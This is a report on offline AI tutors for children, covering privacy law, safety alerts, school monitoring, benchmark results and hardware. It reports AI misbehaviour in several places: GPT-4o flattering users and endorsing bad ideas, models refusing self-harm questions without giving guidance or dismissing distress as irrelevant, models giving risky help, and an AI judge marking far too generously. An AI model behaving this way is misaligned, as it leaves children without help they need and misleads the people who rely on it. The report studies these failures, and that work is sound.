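The EDPB accepts that a controller's role can be limited to one stage of the processing, so receiving crash reports doesn't make the developer responsible for the chats that stay on the laptop. The app could also save each report as a file, which a parent can read and choose to email to the developer. COPPA doesn't cover information that comes from an adult, though the developer would still have GDPR duties for the email.

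### What a school still has to do

A school that keeps learner models on its own tablets has nearly all the duties of any data controller. It must tell pupils and parents what it records and why, keep no more than teaching requires, protect the files, and delete them when it no longer needs them. A public school will usually rely on its public task instead of consent as the legal basis. Because the data stays on the tablets, the school does not need contracts with a model provider or checks on foreign transfers.

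Local storage can make some of the remaining duties harder. A school normally has one month to answer a request for a copy of a pupil's data. If a class takes tablets from a shared trolley, one pupil's record may be spread across six tablets, and the school has to know which ones. A cloud company could find the same records with one search.

The school will probably also need a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis that Article 35 requires before any processing likely to create a high risk for people. European regulators list nine warning signs and advise that two are usually enough to require an assessment. A tutor with a learner model shows at least three, because it scores people, those people are children, and it uses new technology. Running the model on a tablet doesn't remove the need for an assessment, but the assessment should be shorter than one for a cloud tutor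 because there are fewer companies to examine.

Regulators' advice on cars suggests what a good assessment might recommend. The EDPB's *Connected vehicles & mobility data* (2026) recommends that companies process data inside the vehicle where possible, which reduces security risks and gives users more control. Under this guidance, companies should still assess the risks early in the design. If an insurer offers discounts for careful driving, for example, the car or an independent firm should calculate a score where possible, and the insurer should receive only that score.

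A school could apply the same idea to a tutor. The teacher needs to know which pupils add denominators, and the tablet can report that without showing her the sentence about the hospital. The EDPB also wants a simple way to wipe a car's data before the car changes hands. School tablets need one too, because they go to new pupils every year, and the next pupil shouldn't be able to read the last one's chats.

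### The EU AI Act's rules on education

The AI Act regulates many systems according to what people use them for, so a tutor doesn't escape it by running on a tablet. Annex III lists the uses in education that count as high-risk:

- deciding who gets into a school or course, or assigning people to one
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a pupil's learning
- assessing what level of education someone should receive
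- detecting cheating in tests

A local tutor that marks work for a school clearly evaluates learning outcomes. One that uses a learner model to choose the next exercise probably does too, since it uses the results to steer learning. A tutor that only explains fractions when asked might not.

Article 6(3) exempts some systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people by automatically evaluating their personal characteristics from their data. Estimating a pupil's mastery of fractions looks a lot like profiling. It is still debatable whether a simple practice app that repeats a question after a wrong answer should face the same rules as an automatic examiner.

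The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test its accuracy, document how it works, and design it so that people can oversee it and it can record events automatically. A school that uses the system must assign a competent person to supervise it and must keep any logs the school controls for at least six months. Those logs can stay on the school's devices, but a tutor that wipes everything at the end of each lesson would not comply. A family has none of these duties, because the act exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

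These high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them for education to 2 December 2027. Since February 2025, however, the act has banned AI that infers people's emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission reads this ban as covering inferences from biometric data, which include a person's face, voice and way of typing. A school therefore can't use a tutor that detects frustration from a child's voice or the rhythm of her keystrokes, even if the data never leave her tablet. The ban wouldn't cover a tutor that infers frustration only from the content of what she writes. Mentar's developers have ruled out inferring moods altogether. Since August 2026, providers have also had to make sure people know they are talking to an AI unless this is obvious.

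The EU AI Act exempts much free and open-source software, but not high-risk systems or those covered by its bans or its duty to tell people they are talking to an AI. Mentar would not be exempt if its developers offered it to schools for grading, even though its code is public.

### Product and consumer law

A new EU directive on product liability, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product whether it runs on a phone or a server. A person can claim compensation for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for the loss of data that they don't use professionally. If a defective tutor encouraged a child to harm herself, or a faulty update erased two years of her progress, its developer might have to pay. The directive excludes open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a family harmed by a volunteer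 project may have no claim under it.

American product liability is mostly state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide to pursue product-liability claims against Character.AI over the design of its chatbot. The parties settled in early 2026 without a final ruling on liability. The chatbot ran in the cloud, but the claims about its design didn't depend on where it ran.

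Consumer law covers what a developer promises. If a company advertises that nothing leaves the device and its app uploads chats, the FTC can treat the claim as deceptive. This matters most for teenagers, because COPPA stops protecting them at 13. In Europe, consumers have a right to software that works as described and to the updates needed to keep it working. But that right applies only if they pay or provide personal data beyond what the supplier needs to deliver the software or comply with the law. A family that downloads a free local tutor does neither, so if the tutor stops working, the family may have weaker rights than one that paid for a cloud tutor or provided such data to use it.

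A company that sells a local tutor in the EU will also have to keep it secure after the sale. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software that connects to a device or network, and its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. They include fixing security flaws throughout a support period, which is normally at least five years.

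## Supervision and safety without central records

For *MinorBench* (2025), Khoo, Chua and Shong of Singapore's Government Technology Agency studied logs of chatbots that schools had used, with 282 messages from one science class and 26,525 from a general teaching chatbot. One child had written, "My mum says I'm a mistake, am I?" The logs contained no student IDs, which protected the children's privacy but meant the researchers couldn't ask anyone to check on that child. If the child had used a local tutor, the researchers would never have seen the question.

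A company that keeps pupils' chats can lose or misuse them, but its staff can also use them to notice a child in danger or a fault in the model. If a model gives dangerous advice once in 100,000 conversations, a company that handles a million a day will have about ten new examples in its logs each day. Most families whose tutor runs on their own device will never see the fault, and a family that does can't tell whether it has happened to anyone else.

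### How cloud tutors raise an alarm

When Khanmigo's filter flags a chat, the software sends an alert by email and inside the product. According to Khan Academy, the alert goes to the parent if the child has access through her family. At school, it goes to the teacher who set the assignment or, if the child isn't working on one, to the main teachers of all her classes. A remark about self-harm could therefore reach her maths and history teachers at the same time. Khan Academy says it puts safety first and acknowledges that the filter sometimes flags harmless messages as a result.

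MagicSchool's *Student Moderations* describes "urgent" alerts for a counsellor or administrator and "flagged" alerts that a teacher can review later. Skill Struck's Chat for Schools chatbot stops responding on the topic when a pupil mentions self-harm. Staff get an email only if the school has enabled notifications, according to Skill Struck's *What Happens When a Student Is Flagged for Self-Harm or Violent Language*.

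ChatGPT sends alerts to parents who have linked their account to their teenager's. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) explains that parents can't read the chats by default. If the software and trained reviewers detect signs of serious self-harm, the company may notify the parents, but it shares only what they need to protect the child. Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) pointed out that teenagers could turn these controls off when they launched in September 2025. The company added alerts for accounts it had deactivated over violence in July 2026 (OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI*, 2026) and alerts about eating disorders in August (OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

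These alerts often fail. Common Sense Media's research arm tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the August launch. Its testers wrote openly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no parent received an alert. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* adds that alerts came only for accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations. ChatGPT also failed to refer teenagers to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where it should have. OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026).

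If the institute is right that alerts depend on an account's history, a company that deletes chats after a day would better protect pupils' privacy but might notice fewer pupils in danger. A local tutor doesn't have this disadvantage, because its filter can use months of chats stored on the laptop.

### How small models answer children

A local tutor has no staff to review its chats, so a child's safety depends first on the model's replies. Local AI Master's *Kid-Safe Local AI Finder* (2026), a guide for parents, warns that running a model locally doesn't make it safe and that open models will answer almost anything. Results from tests with children's questions are more mixed, and models often refuse when a child needs help.

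*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) tested 13 models on 500 questions that a child aged 7 to 11 might ask, on subjects such as self-harm, bullying and online privacy. It based the questions on situations that parents, teachers and childcare workers had described online, and asked them in three ways: with no sign that a child was asking, with wording that implied a child, and with an instruction giving the child's age. Another AI model scored each reply from 1 to 5 for safety, suitability for the age, emotional support, moral guidance and boundaries. The table shows average scores for three models small enough for a laptop, one larger open model and one cloud model.

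| Model | No sign of a child | Child implied | Age stated | Self-harm questions, age stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 2.79 | 3.03 | 3.87 | 3.66 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 2.74 | 3.52 | 4.40 | 4.04 |
| Qwen 3.5, 4 billion | 2.94 | 3.90 | 4.61 | 4.22 |
| Qwen 3.6, 27 billion | 3.14 | 4.29 | 4.98 | 4.94 |
| GPT-5 Mini (cloud) | 3.06 | 3.99 | 4.87 | 4.72 |

Every model scored higher when told the child's age, and two of the small models then scored higher than GPT-5 Mini did when the wording only implied a child. A local tutor can take the age from the pupil's profile on the device. The choice of model also matters. Local AI Master suggests Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters for an 11-year-old's homework, but that model scored lowest of all 13 once they were given the age.

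The average scores hide two serious failures. When nothing indicated that the user was a child, 83.8% of the replies about self-harm were refusals without adequate guidance. Of 65 replies to questions in which a parent or relative might be hurting the child, about a quarter recommended talking to a parent or relative without ruling out the person responsible, and only 31% explicitly suggested an adult who wasn't involved.

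The smaller Llama and Gemma models were also among those whose replies worsened most over five exchanges with an AI model playing a child, mainly because they refused more often and became less supportive. The small Llama model did much worse in Urdu than in English, scoring 1.27 against 2.79 when nothing indicated that the user was a child. The scores are approximate because the researchers didn't check the AI judge directly against experts' scores.

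Some tests count refusals as successes, though refusing can be the wrong response. In one, Khoo and colleagues put 299 unsuitable questions to six models. Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, refused 8% of the questions when its instructions said only that it was a teaching assistant for children. It refused 93% when they said it was a maths tutor for 12-year-olds and should ignore anything irrelevant. A developer could easily copy those instructions and believe the tutor was safe. But if the tutor dismissed "My mum says I'm a mistake" as irrelevant to maths, it would fail the child who wrote it.

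In a harder test, an AI model played pupils and teachers who hid a risky request inside ordinary schoolwork. Park, Han and colleagues (2026), in *EduZone*, found that Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters gave the risky help in 63% of cases, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion in 39%, and Gemma 4 with 12 billion in 18%. Cloud models varied as much, from 11% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 56% for GPT-4o mini. These rates overstate the physical danger because the most common failures were helping with cheating and doing too much of a pupil's thinking. For harmful content alone, such as self-harm, drugs or hacking, the average across ten models was 33%.

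Larger models have weaknesses too. *CAREBench* (2026) found child-safety gaps in every leading model it covered. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) tested 13 models on situations such as meeting an online contact in person, and 79% of the scores on those items were negative. Moving a tutor to the cloud therefore doesn't guarantee better replies, though it lets a company use a model too large for a laptop.

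### Filters, a second model and a helpline

A local tutor can also check messages before and after the model sees them. The simplest filter, a list of phrases, catches "kill myself" but misses "I don't want to wake up tomorrow", and it may flag "this homework is killing me". A second model, called a guard, can assess the whole message and the draft answer.

Park and colleagues tested guard models on a sample of 260 scenarios. Without a guard, the tutoring models gave risky help in 31.5% of the cases involving harmful content. Qwen3Guard, a general guard, cut this to 6.4%, while Llama Guard 3 cut it only to 20.5%. ShieldGemma cut it to 3.3% after the researchers added a list of school-related risks to its instructions. Adding the same list, along with safety rules, to the tutoring model's own instructions cut it to 14.1% without a second model.

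These guards have 8 or 9 billion parameters. Even after quantisation, the smallest takes 4 GB, so a laptop with 8 GB of memory can't comfortably run it alongside the tutoring model. The test didn't include much smaller guards, such as a version of Llama Guard with about a billion parameters. Guards also delay replies. If the tutor writes seven words a second and the guard has to approve the whole answer, a child waits about 14 seconds before seeing a 100-word reply. Checking each sentence separately is faster, but the guard may miss a danger that appears only in the full answer.

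Quantisation can also weaken a model's safety training, so a developer should test the compressed file that pupils will use rather than rely on results for the original. *SafeShield* (2026), a framework for making small models safer in use, cites research on this problem and on filters light enough to run on a device.

When the filter detects possible self-harm, the app can show a message that a child-protection specialist wrote in advance. This is safer than letting the model write one, because a model can invent a phone number. European countries reserve the number 116 111 for child helplines, so a tutor sold across Europe can display it without looking up a local one. The app can show the message offline, but the child still needs a phone to call.

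The app can also keep a record for a parent to open, containing either the whole chat or only a note that a serious subject came up. A developer could also let the tablet send an adult chosen by the family a short alert that leaves out the chat, such as "Please talk to Mia today". This needs a network connection, and no trained reviewer would check for false alarms first. The alert would also do harm if the chosen adult were the person hurting the child.

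### When a model is faulty and the laptop is offline

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had started to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. The company could withdraw the update for everyone by changing the model on its own servers.

When a local tutor has a fault, its developer first has to find out about it. Without logs, the developer depends on its own tests and on families who report bad answers. It then has to get a corrected version onto every device. If 90% of 10,000 laptops install the update within a week, 1,000 are still running the faulty model. The developer may be unable to warn their owners, because a tutor without accounts has no list of email addresses.

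A family that protects its privacy by using a firewall to block the tutor's network access also blocks corrections to the tutor. A school can install the update from a USB stick, as long as it keeps a list of which laptops have the tutor. Developers can help by keeping the filter's rules separate from the model, so that an urgent fix is a few kilobytes instead of several gigabytes.

A developer could also give the tutor an expiry date. After 90 days without an update, for example, it could offer only fixed exercises until an adult updates it. This limits how long a dangerous fault can last, but it takes the tutor away from children with the least reliable internet access. A reasonable compromise would be to let the tutor keep helping with schoolwork and show the helpline message for anything personal.

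### What school monitoring has achieved

American schools have for years used software to look for signs of danger in pupils' writing. In a 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, *Hidden Harms*, 89% of teachers said their school used monitoring technology. Almost half of American schoolchildren use school devices with software that looks for signs of self-harm or suicide, according to a New York Times investigation cited in Reason's *Does Spying on Laptops Really Prevent High School Suicides?* (2024).

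Gaggle, one of the best-known products, scans what pupils write in their school accounts. Futurism reports that it flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months in Lawrence, Kansas, and that two-thirds of them were not a concern, which leaves about 400 that may have deserved attention. In Vancouver, Washington, nearly 2,200 pupils, about a tenth of the district, were the subject of an alert in a year. Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* describes a pupil called to the principal's office over a short story with a mildly violent scene.

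Even an accurate filter raises many false alarms when few pupils are in danger. Suppose 50 of a district's 10,000 pupils are at serious risk. A filter that identifies 80% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of the others produces 40 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so fewer than a third of its alerts are correct. A less sensitive filter would raise fewer false alarms but miss more of the pupils at risk.

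The companies give more favourable figures. In Gaggle's *Guardian Angel or Big Brother?*, users put the share of false alarms at 15%. They also said monitoring had helped prevent a median of one suicide for every 200 pupils over two years. That would be 250 per 100,000 pupils a year, about 25 times the actual suicide rate among Americans aged 15 to 19. Staff presumably counted many pupils who would have survived without an alert. Monitoring may have saved some pupils, but the figure can't show how many.

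The response to an alert matters as much as the alert's accuracy. Chele Pierce, a school counsellor in Vancouver, values even false alarms as a chance to meet pupils she might not otherwise know. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, according to WUSF's *Students have been called to the office — and even arrested* (2025). Some of those hospitalisations may have saved lives, but critics say others traumatised pupils over offhand remarks. The digital-rights group EFF argues that schools without enough mental-health staff often pass alerts to police officers who aren't trained for such crises. EFF also cites a RAND study as evidence that the software may do more harm than good. RAND itself was more cautious, because it found little research on either benefits or harms.

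Monitoring can harm pupils even when staff mean well. Records from Vancouver show that at least six pupils were potentially outed to school officials after writing about their sexual orientation or gender identity, according to Newsday. The legal scholar Citron (2024) argues that surveillance makes children less willing to explore unusual ideas and damages their trust in teachers. She would bar schools from using surveillance software unless its makers can show that it works.

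### Monitoring software that reads a local tutor

Monitoring software on a school laptop may also be able to read a local tutor's chats. EFF says administrators who use GoGuardian, another monitoring product, can see pupils' browsing histories, documents and apps. Some tools read text before a pupil sends it. The Emancipator's *Watched how school surveillance is reshaping the freedom of American childhood* (2026) reports that schools have suspended pupils over an unsent email.

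The risk depends on how the monitoring works. A browser extension can read chats with a tutor that runs in a web page, while a screen-capture program can read chats with any tutor, wherever its model runs. Gaggle mainly scans school email and documents, so it would find a local chat only if the pupil copied it there. If the monitoring company stores the captured chats on its own servers, the school has recreated the central archive the local tutor was meant to avoid, now held by a company the pupil may never have heard of.

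A school that wants the privacy of a local tutor has to exclude the tutor from its monitoring. If it decides not to, it should tell pupils plainly that staff or a company may read their chats. The same applies to parental-control software on a family laptop.

### The same secret at seven and at sixteen

Privacy from companies and privacy from parents and teachers can conflict. If a parent reads a local tutor's record every evening, no company receives it, but the child has less privacy at home than a teenager whose parents can't read her ChatGPT conversations.

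The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which every UN member except the United States has ratified, forbids arbitrary interference with a child's privacy, including her correspondence (Article 16). It also requires states to protect her from violence, including violence by those who care for her (Article 19). Article 5 recognises parents' right to guide her in a way that fits her "evolving capacities", so they should leave more decisions to her as she matures.

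General Comment 25, which the UN's Committee on the Rights of the Child issued in 2021, applies these rights to digital technology. It opposes routine or indiscriminate surveillance and calls for any surveillance to use the least intrusive method that achieves its purpose. It also warns that careless monitoring by parents may stop a child from contacting a helpline. The comment isn't binding, but it is the committee's guidance on how states should apply the Convention.

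Suppose a seven-year-old and a sixteen-year-old each type into a local tutor, "Mum's boyfriend hits me when she's out. Don't tell anyone."

The case for supervision is strongest for the seven-year-old. She may not know that what is happening is wrong, and she can't easily get help herself. An adult needs to find out, even though she asked the tutor to keep the secret. A cloud tutor might alert her mother, who may know nothing about the violence. A local tutor at home can urge the girl to tell her teacher, but if she doesn't, perhaps nobody will find out. On a school tablet, the tutor could send a short alert to the member of staff responsible for child protection. The record at home should not show her words to anyone who opens it, because that person could be the boyfriend.

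The sixteen-year-old has the same right to protection from violence, but he can phone a helpline himself and understand what might follow a report to the police. If he expects his mother to read the chat, he may write nothing, and then neither she nor the tutor can help him. The tutor should encourage him to seek help, explain his options and offer to help him write to an adult he trusts. It should send an alert without his agreement only if his life seems in immediate danger, which is also when many counsellors would break confidence.

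If the secret were "I think I'm gay", there would be no violence to report at either age. A filter that alerts a parent could expose the child to rejection or punishment without protecting her from anything. The seven-year-old's parents might still reasonably look at her schoolwork and ask what she has been talking about. Reading all of the sixteen-year-old's conversations would be hard to justify under General Comment 25.

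These differences suggest that settings should change with age. A young child's tutor could show parents the child's progress and general topics, but leave passages about harm at home out of the record parents can see. A teenager's tutor could show parents only what the teenager chooses to share. Before the first conversation, the app should explain who can read the chats and when it will send an alert. This matters most for teenagers on monitored school laptops, because a teacher who reads about violence at home may have a legal duty to report it, regardless of what the tutor has promised the pupil.

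## How well small local models teach, and on which devices

When a pupil writes 3/4 + 1/2 = 4/6, a tutor has to give the right answer, 5/4, detect that she added the numerators and denominators separately, and explain the method in words she can follow. Most importantly, the tutor should leave her able to do the next sum without help. A model can be good at one of these tasks and bad at another. Researchers mostly test answers and explanations, because measuring learning requires testing pupils before and after they use the tutor. None of the studies below measured what pupils learn from a model small enough to run on an ordinary school laptop.

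### Three tutors that work offline

Arapai, a program from Soroti University in Uganda, teaches quadratic equations to secondary-school pupils (Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues, *Arapai*, 2026). It uses Gemma 2B, a Google model from 2024 with about 2 billion parameters, quantised to 4 bits. Pupils start with a few diagnostic questions. Those who get 70% right go straight to practice, while the others first get an explanation from the model and a worked example from a stored set. Two correct answers in a row make the questions harder, and two wrong ones make them easier.

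Program code, rather than the model, checks each answer, because Walusimbi and colleagues expected a compressed model of this size to accept wrong solutions. The code then passes the type of error to the model, which explains it. The code marks all 90 current exercises correctly, but these cover only one of about 14 units in the maths syllabus and are limited to multiple-choice, numerical and one-step algebra questions.

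On a laptop with an older Intel i5 processor, 8 GB of memory and no graphics card, the team measured an average of 3.2 seconds for a 150-token explanation over 50 runs. That looks too fast, because the processor would have to read the 1.1 GB model 47 times a second, once for each token. This is more than 50 GB a second, which is beyond processors of that generation. Many explanations were probably shorter than the 150-token limit. Even at a quarter of the reported speed, a pupil would wait only about 13 seconds.

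The evidence that Arapai teaches well is thin. About 90 people, including technical judges, lecturers, officials and teachers, saw demonstrations and gave very favourable informal comments. The team used no questionnaire and tested no pupils, though it plans a controlled trial.

An AI tutor from Rice University in Texas searches biology textbooks for passages to add to its model's input, but the added passages made its answers less accurate. In *Towards an Efficient, Customizable, and Accessible AI Tutor*, Hevia, Arredondo and Kumar (2025) tested it on the 454 high-school and college biology questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test. The largest of their three models, SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion parameters, got 41% right without passages and 33% with two added. The other two, with 135 million parameters each, scored 20% to 22% either way, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

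The extra text seems to have caused the trouble. When the researchers put the letter of the correct answer in the input, the largest model scored 96%, but adding the two passages cut this to 73%. Zerhoudi's team got much better results from retrieval with newer local models, so the weakness may be limited to very small or older ones. Hevia and colleagues did not test the tutor with pupils or report its speed. They hope to run it on phones and on the Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap computer on a single circuit board.

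*LLMersion* (Guo, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan for language tutors that run at home. The first version, LLMersion-1, teaches English to Chinese speakers. The system combines a language model of 1 to 4 billion parameters with smaller models for speech, translation and pronunciation. It reads the learner's own documents aloud, discusses them with her, and corrects what she says and writes. With a 3-billion-parameter language model, the whole system takes about 5 GB of memory.

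Guo and colleagues didn't measure the program's speed on cheap hardware. They cite hobbyists' figures, which put a 3-billion-parameter model at 5 to 15 tokens a second on entry-level laptop processors and 4 to 9 on an $80 board. At 4 tokens a second, a learner waits about 13 seconds for a forty-word reply. In free conversation, the pronunciation check compares the learner's speech with the words that the speech recogniser transcribed, so it misses the mistake if she means "ship" but says "sheep". The team claims no gains in learning and hasn't yet given anyone the 20-item questionnaire it wrote for users.

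| | Arapai | Rice biology tutor | LLMersion-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 2B at 4 bits | SmolLM and SmolLM2, 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters | 1 to 4 billion parameters, plus speech models |
| Hardware | i5 laptop, 8 GB | Phones and Raspberry Pi 5 planned | $227 laptop or $80 board proposed |
| Test | Demonstrations to about 90 people | 454 multiple-choice questions | None with learners |
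| Result | Informal praise | At best 41% correct, or 33% with textbooks | Estimates of memory, speed and cost |
| What it measured | Opinions | Answers | Neither answers nor learning |

### Finding the mistake

Small models are weakest at working out what a pupil did wrong. In *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026) had models reply to 1,000 maths solutions, some right and some wrong, and used GPT-5 to check the replies for factual errors, including wrong numbers and invented details about the pupil's work. GPT-5's own replies passed 96.2% of the time, though that figure may be inflated because GPT-5 was grading itself. Replies from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 passed 11.7% of the time, and 3.1% when the solution contained a mistake.

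Further training on tutoring conversations and on pairs of better and worse replies helped the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 a great deal. The model was also given the correct solution and told whether the pupil's answer was right. Its pass rate rose from 13.7% to 70.1%, but was only 57% when the pupil had made a mistake. A child who adds denominators would have roughly a two-in-five chance of getting a reply with an error.

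Ten human raters, all language-technology students or professors, then compared replies to 35 of the problems. They preferred the trained 8-billion-parameter model to GPT-5 in 54.3% of cases, mainly because GPT-5 tended to give away the answer. The sample is too small to show that the local model is better, but it shows that a more accurate model isn't always the better tutor. Neither test measured learning, and the solutions attributed to pupils came from other AI models.

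A developer can do much of this work for a small model by storing the correct answers and common misconceptions in the app, as Arapai does in a simple form. Large models get such help too. In a British school trial that Google ran with LearnLM, its model for teaching, the software gave the model the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it, according to *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). Stored answers and misconceptions work for set exercises, but not for a question the pupil brings from her own worksheet.

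### How far small models have improved

*CSTutorBench* (Lane and Kageler, 2026) gives the clearest comparison between generations of models. Lane and Kageler wrote 17 questions that a pupil aged about 11 to 14 might ask while programming a simulated robot, and scored 11 models' replies on accuracy, tone, brevity and other qualities of good tutoring. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the replies first, and a person reviewed the scores. The table gives scores as percentages of the available points.

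| Model | Parameters | Overall | Accuracy | Hints without giving the solution | Builds on earlier attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 50 | 47 | 56 | 8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4 billion | 72 | 71 | 75 | 33 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 9 billion | 79 | 85 | 69 | 67 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 69 | 76 | 81 | 50 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 89 | 94 | 81 | 58 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 120 billion | 73 | 85 | 81 | 25 |

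In one generation, Google's 4-billion-parameter model gained 22 points and overtook the previous 27-billion-parameter one. The "E" in its name stands for "effective", and the full file contains considerably more than 4 billion parameters, so it only just fits on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. Size still matters within a generation, as the 17-point gap between the two Gemma 4 models shows. Most models also improved when Lane and Kageler wrote longer instructions, by 11 points on average, but they tested the new instructions on the same 17 questions that had led them to make the change. Their study included no pupils and none of the leading cloud models.

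A small model can explain things clearly without knowing the subject well. Lamouille (2025), in *Benchmarking and Deploying Local Language Models for Social Educational Robots*, used GPT-4o mini to rate models' answers to ten questions that a student might ask, such as a request to explain gravity simply. Among models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 got the highest rating for teaching, but it did about as well as guessing on MMLU questions in subjects such as logic and economics. Small models lose some marks on MMLU because they don't answer in the required format. Even so, a pupil who reads a clear, friendly explanation can't tell that the model often gets facts wrong.

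Marking against a strict checklist suits small models better. *Rubric-Based Assessment of Student Reports Using Small Language Models* (Kafle, Vykopal and Švábenský, 2027) compared four local models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss, using reports by 35 teams of university students. On whether a report said the team had taken down a fraudulent website, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 agreed with the instructors 97% of the time and gpt-oss 89%. On whether a document had all the right sections with meaningful content, Gemma agreed with them at most 54% of the time and gpt-oss 40%. The small models ran on graphics cards with 12 to 16 GB of memory. A computer without such a card couldn't finish marking the reports that contained pictures.

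Free-form marking is riskier. When Lane and Kageler tried a 14-billion-parameter model as a judge, it scored a set of replies at 91% to 96%, while a person had scored them at 61%. A tutor that marked this generously would tell many pupils they had understood something when they hadn't.

### What learners gain from AI tutors

The largest of these learning studies suggests that a tutor doesn't need the most powerful model. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,383 people, mostly aged 18 to 23, on questions like those in the GRE, an American exam for entry to graduate school. Between two tests, each person spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with a human tutor, or watching unrelated videos. AI tutoring raised scores by about 6 percentage points more than the videos did, or one and a half to two extra correct answers out of 27. On average, AI tutoring was statistically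 equivalent to human tutoring.

Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, which anyone can download, was one of the tutors that individually matched the human tutors. Its computing cost 7 cents a session. The study didn't correct for testing many tutors separately, so luck may have played a part. The model needs about 16 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter, so running it locally takes an unusually good computer.

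Speed may matter as well as quality. In the maths sessions, students tended to send more messages when replies came faster. Sending more messages was associated with more correct practice, which was associated with larger gains. Other differences between faster and slower models may explain this pattern, but it still makes a 13-second wait worrying.

Results from schools vary more. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a trial of Medly, an AI tutoring platform, with pupils preparing for GCSE science exams, taken in England at about 16. Those offered Medly scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than those who revised as usual, enough to move an average pupil ahead of about 13 more pupils in every 100. But 31% of the 929 pupils who started didn't take the final test, and more of these were in the comparison group, which could have distorted the result.

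Khanmigo had a much smaller effect in a two-year trial in 18 American middle schools. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) reports an effect of 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year on standardised tests. Khan Academy's exercises without generative AI achieve about 0.10 at the same level of use, and human tutoring achieves 0.32. The main problem was that pupils rarely used the tutor, engaging with it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes.

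Asher and colleagues' own experiment suggests that a local model most needs to be able to guide pupils with questions. They taught 400 adults to write equations for problems about fences. After a mistake, some people saw only the correct equation, some got a standard explanation, and some got an explanation of their particular error from Gemini 3.5 Flash. A fourth group had a conversation with the same model, which asked questions to guide them towards the answer, and they resolved 64% of their mistakes this way. They scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on the final test than those who got explanations, though their sessions took nearly twice as long. The personalised explanations had no measurable benefit over the standard ones.

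If the same is true of children, a local tutor loses little by showing explanations that a teacher wrote in advance. Asking a useful next question after each wrong answer is harder, and on Lane and Kageler's questions small models were poor at building on a pupil's earlier attempts. Storing the solution in the app would help with this too, since Gemini also had the correct equation and a written explanation to work from.

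### What schools own

Many schools bought their devices for browsing and typing. The table lists typical specifications and the size of model each device can run at 4-bit precision while leaving memory for a conversation and other software.

| Device | Memory | Price new | Realistic model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic school Chromebook | 4 or 8 GB | About $200–350 | 1 billion parameters with 4 GB, 3–4 billion with 8 GB |
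| Samsung Galaxy A16 5G, a budget phone | 4 GB | $200 at launch | 1 billion |
| Basic iPad, 2025 | 6 GB | $349 at launch | 1–3 billion |
| iPhone 15 Pro, 2023 | 8 GB | $999 at launch | 2–4 billion |
| Entry-level laptop | 16 GB | $227 in one shop's listing | 8 billion, slowly |
| Laptop for professional work | 32 GB | Usually over $1,000 | 31 billion, very slowly |

The cheapest devices can therefore run only the kind of model that did little better than guessing in Lamouille's test. The built-in models don't help much, since Google's browser model isn't available on standard Chromebooks and the 2025 iPad can't run Apple's. A Chromebook with 8 GB of memory is more promising. Its processor is often similar to those in the hobbyists' tests, so a 3-billion-parameter model might write 4 to 11 words a second, about as fast as a child reads.

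The $227 laptop price comes from Guo and colleagues, who call it a snapshot, not a market average. At that price, a school with 600 pupils would pay about $136,000 to replace every pupil's device. The $80 board also needs a screen and a keyboard. It dates from 2023, and memory has become more expensive since. The older Raspberry Pi 4 board is too slow for this work. In Lamouille's tests, most models above 2 billion parameters produced only 1 to 1.5 tokens a second on it.

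### Who gains from working offline

A cloud tutor is often no use to pupils without a reliable connection. Guo and colleagues cite UN figures that 2.6 billion people worldwide were offline in 2024. Walusimbi and colleagues cite figures that only 9% of rural Ugandans use the internet, and they estimate that the data for online learning costs $2 to $5 per pupil each month. Arapai's 1.5 GB installer fits on a memory card that a teacher can carry from school to school.

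Local tutors remove the cost of a connection but need a more expensive device. In low- and middle-income countries, even a basic internet phone costs 18% of an average monthly income, and 51% for the poorest fifth of people. A $200 laptop used by one pupil would take three to eight years to pay for itself in saved data. If four pupils shared it, it would take ten months to two years, so a shared computer room makes more sense than a laptop for each child.

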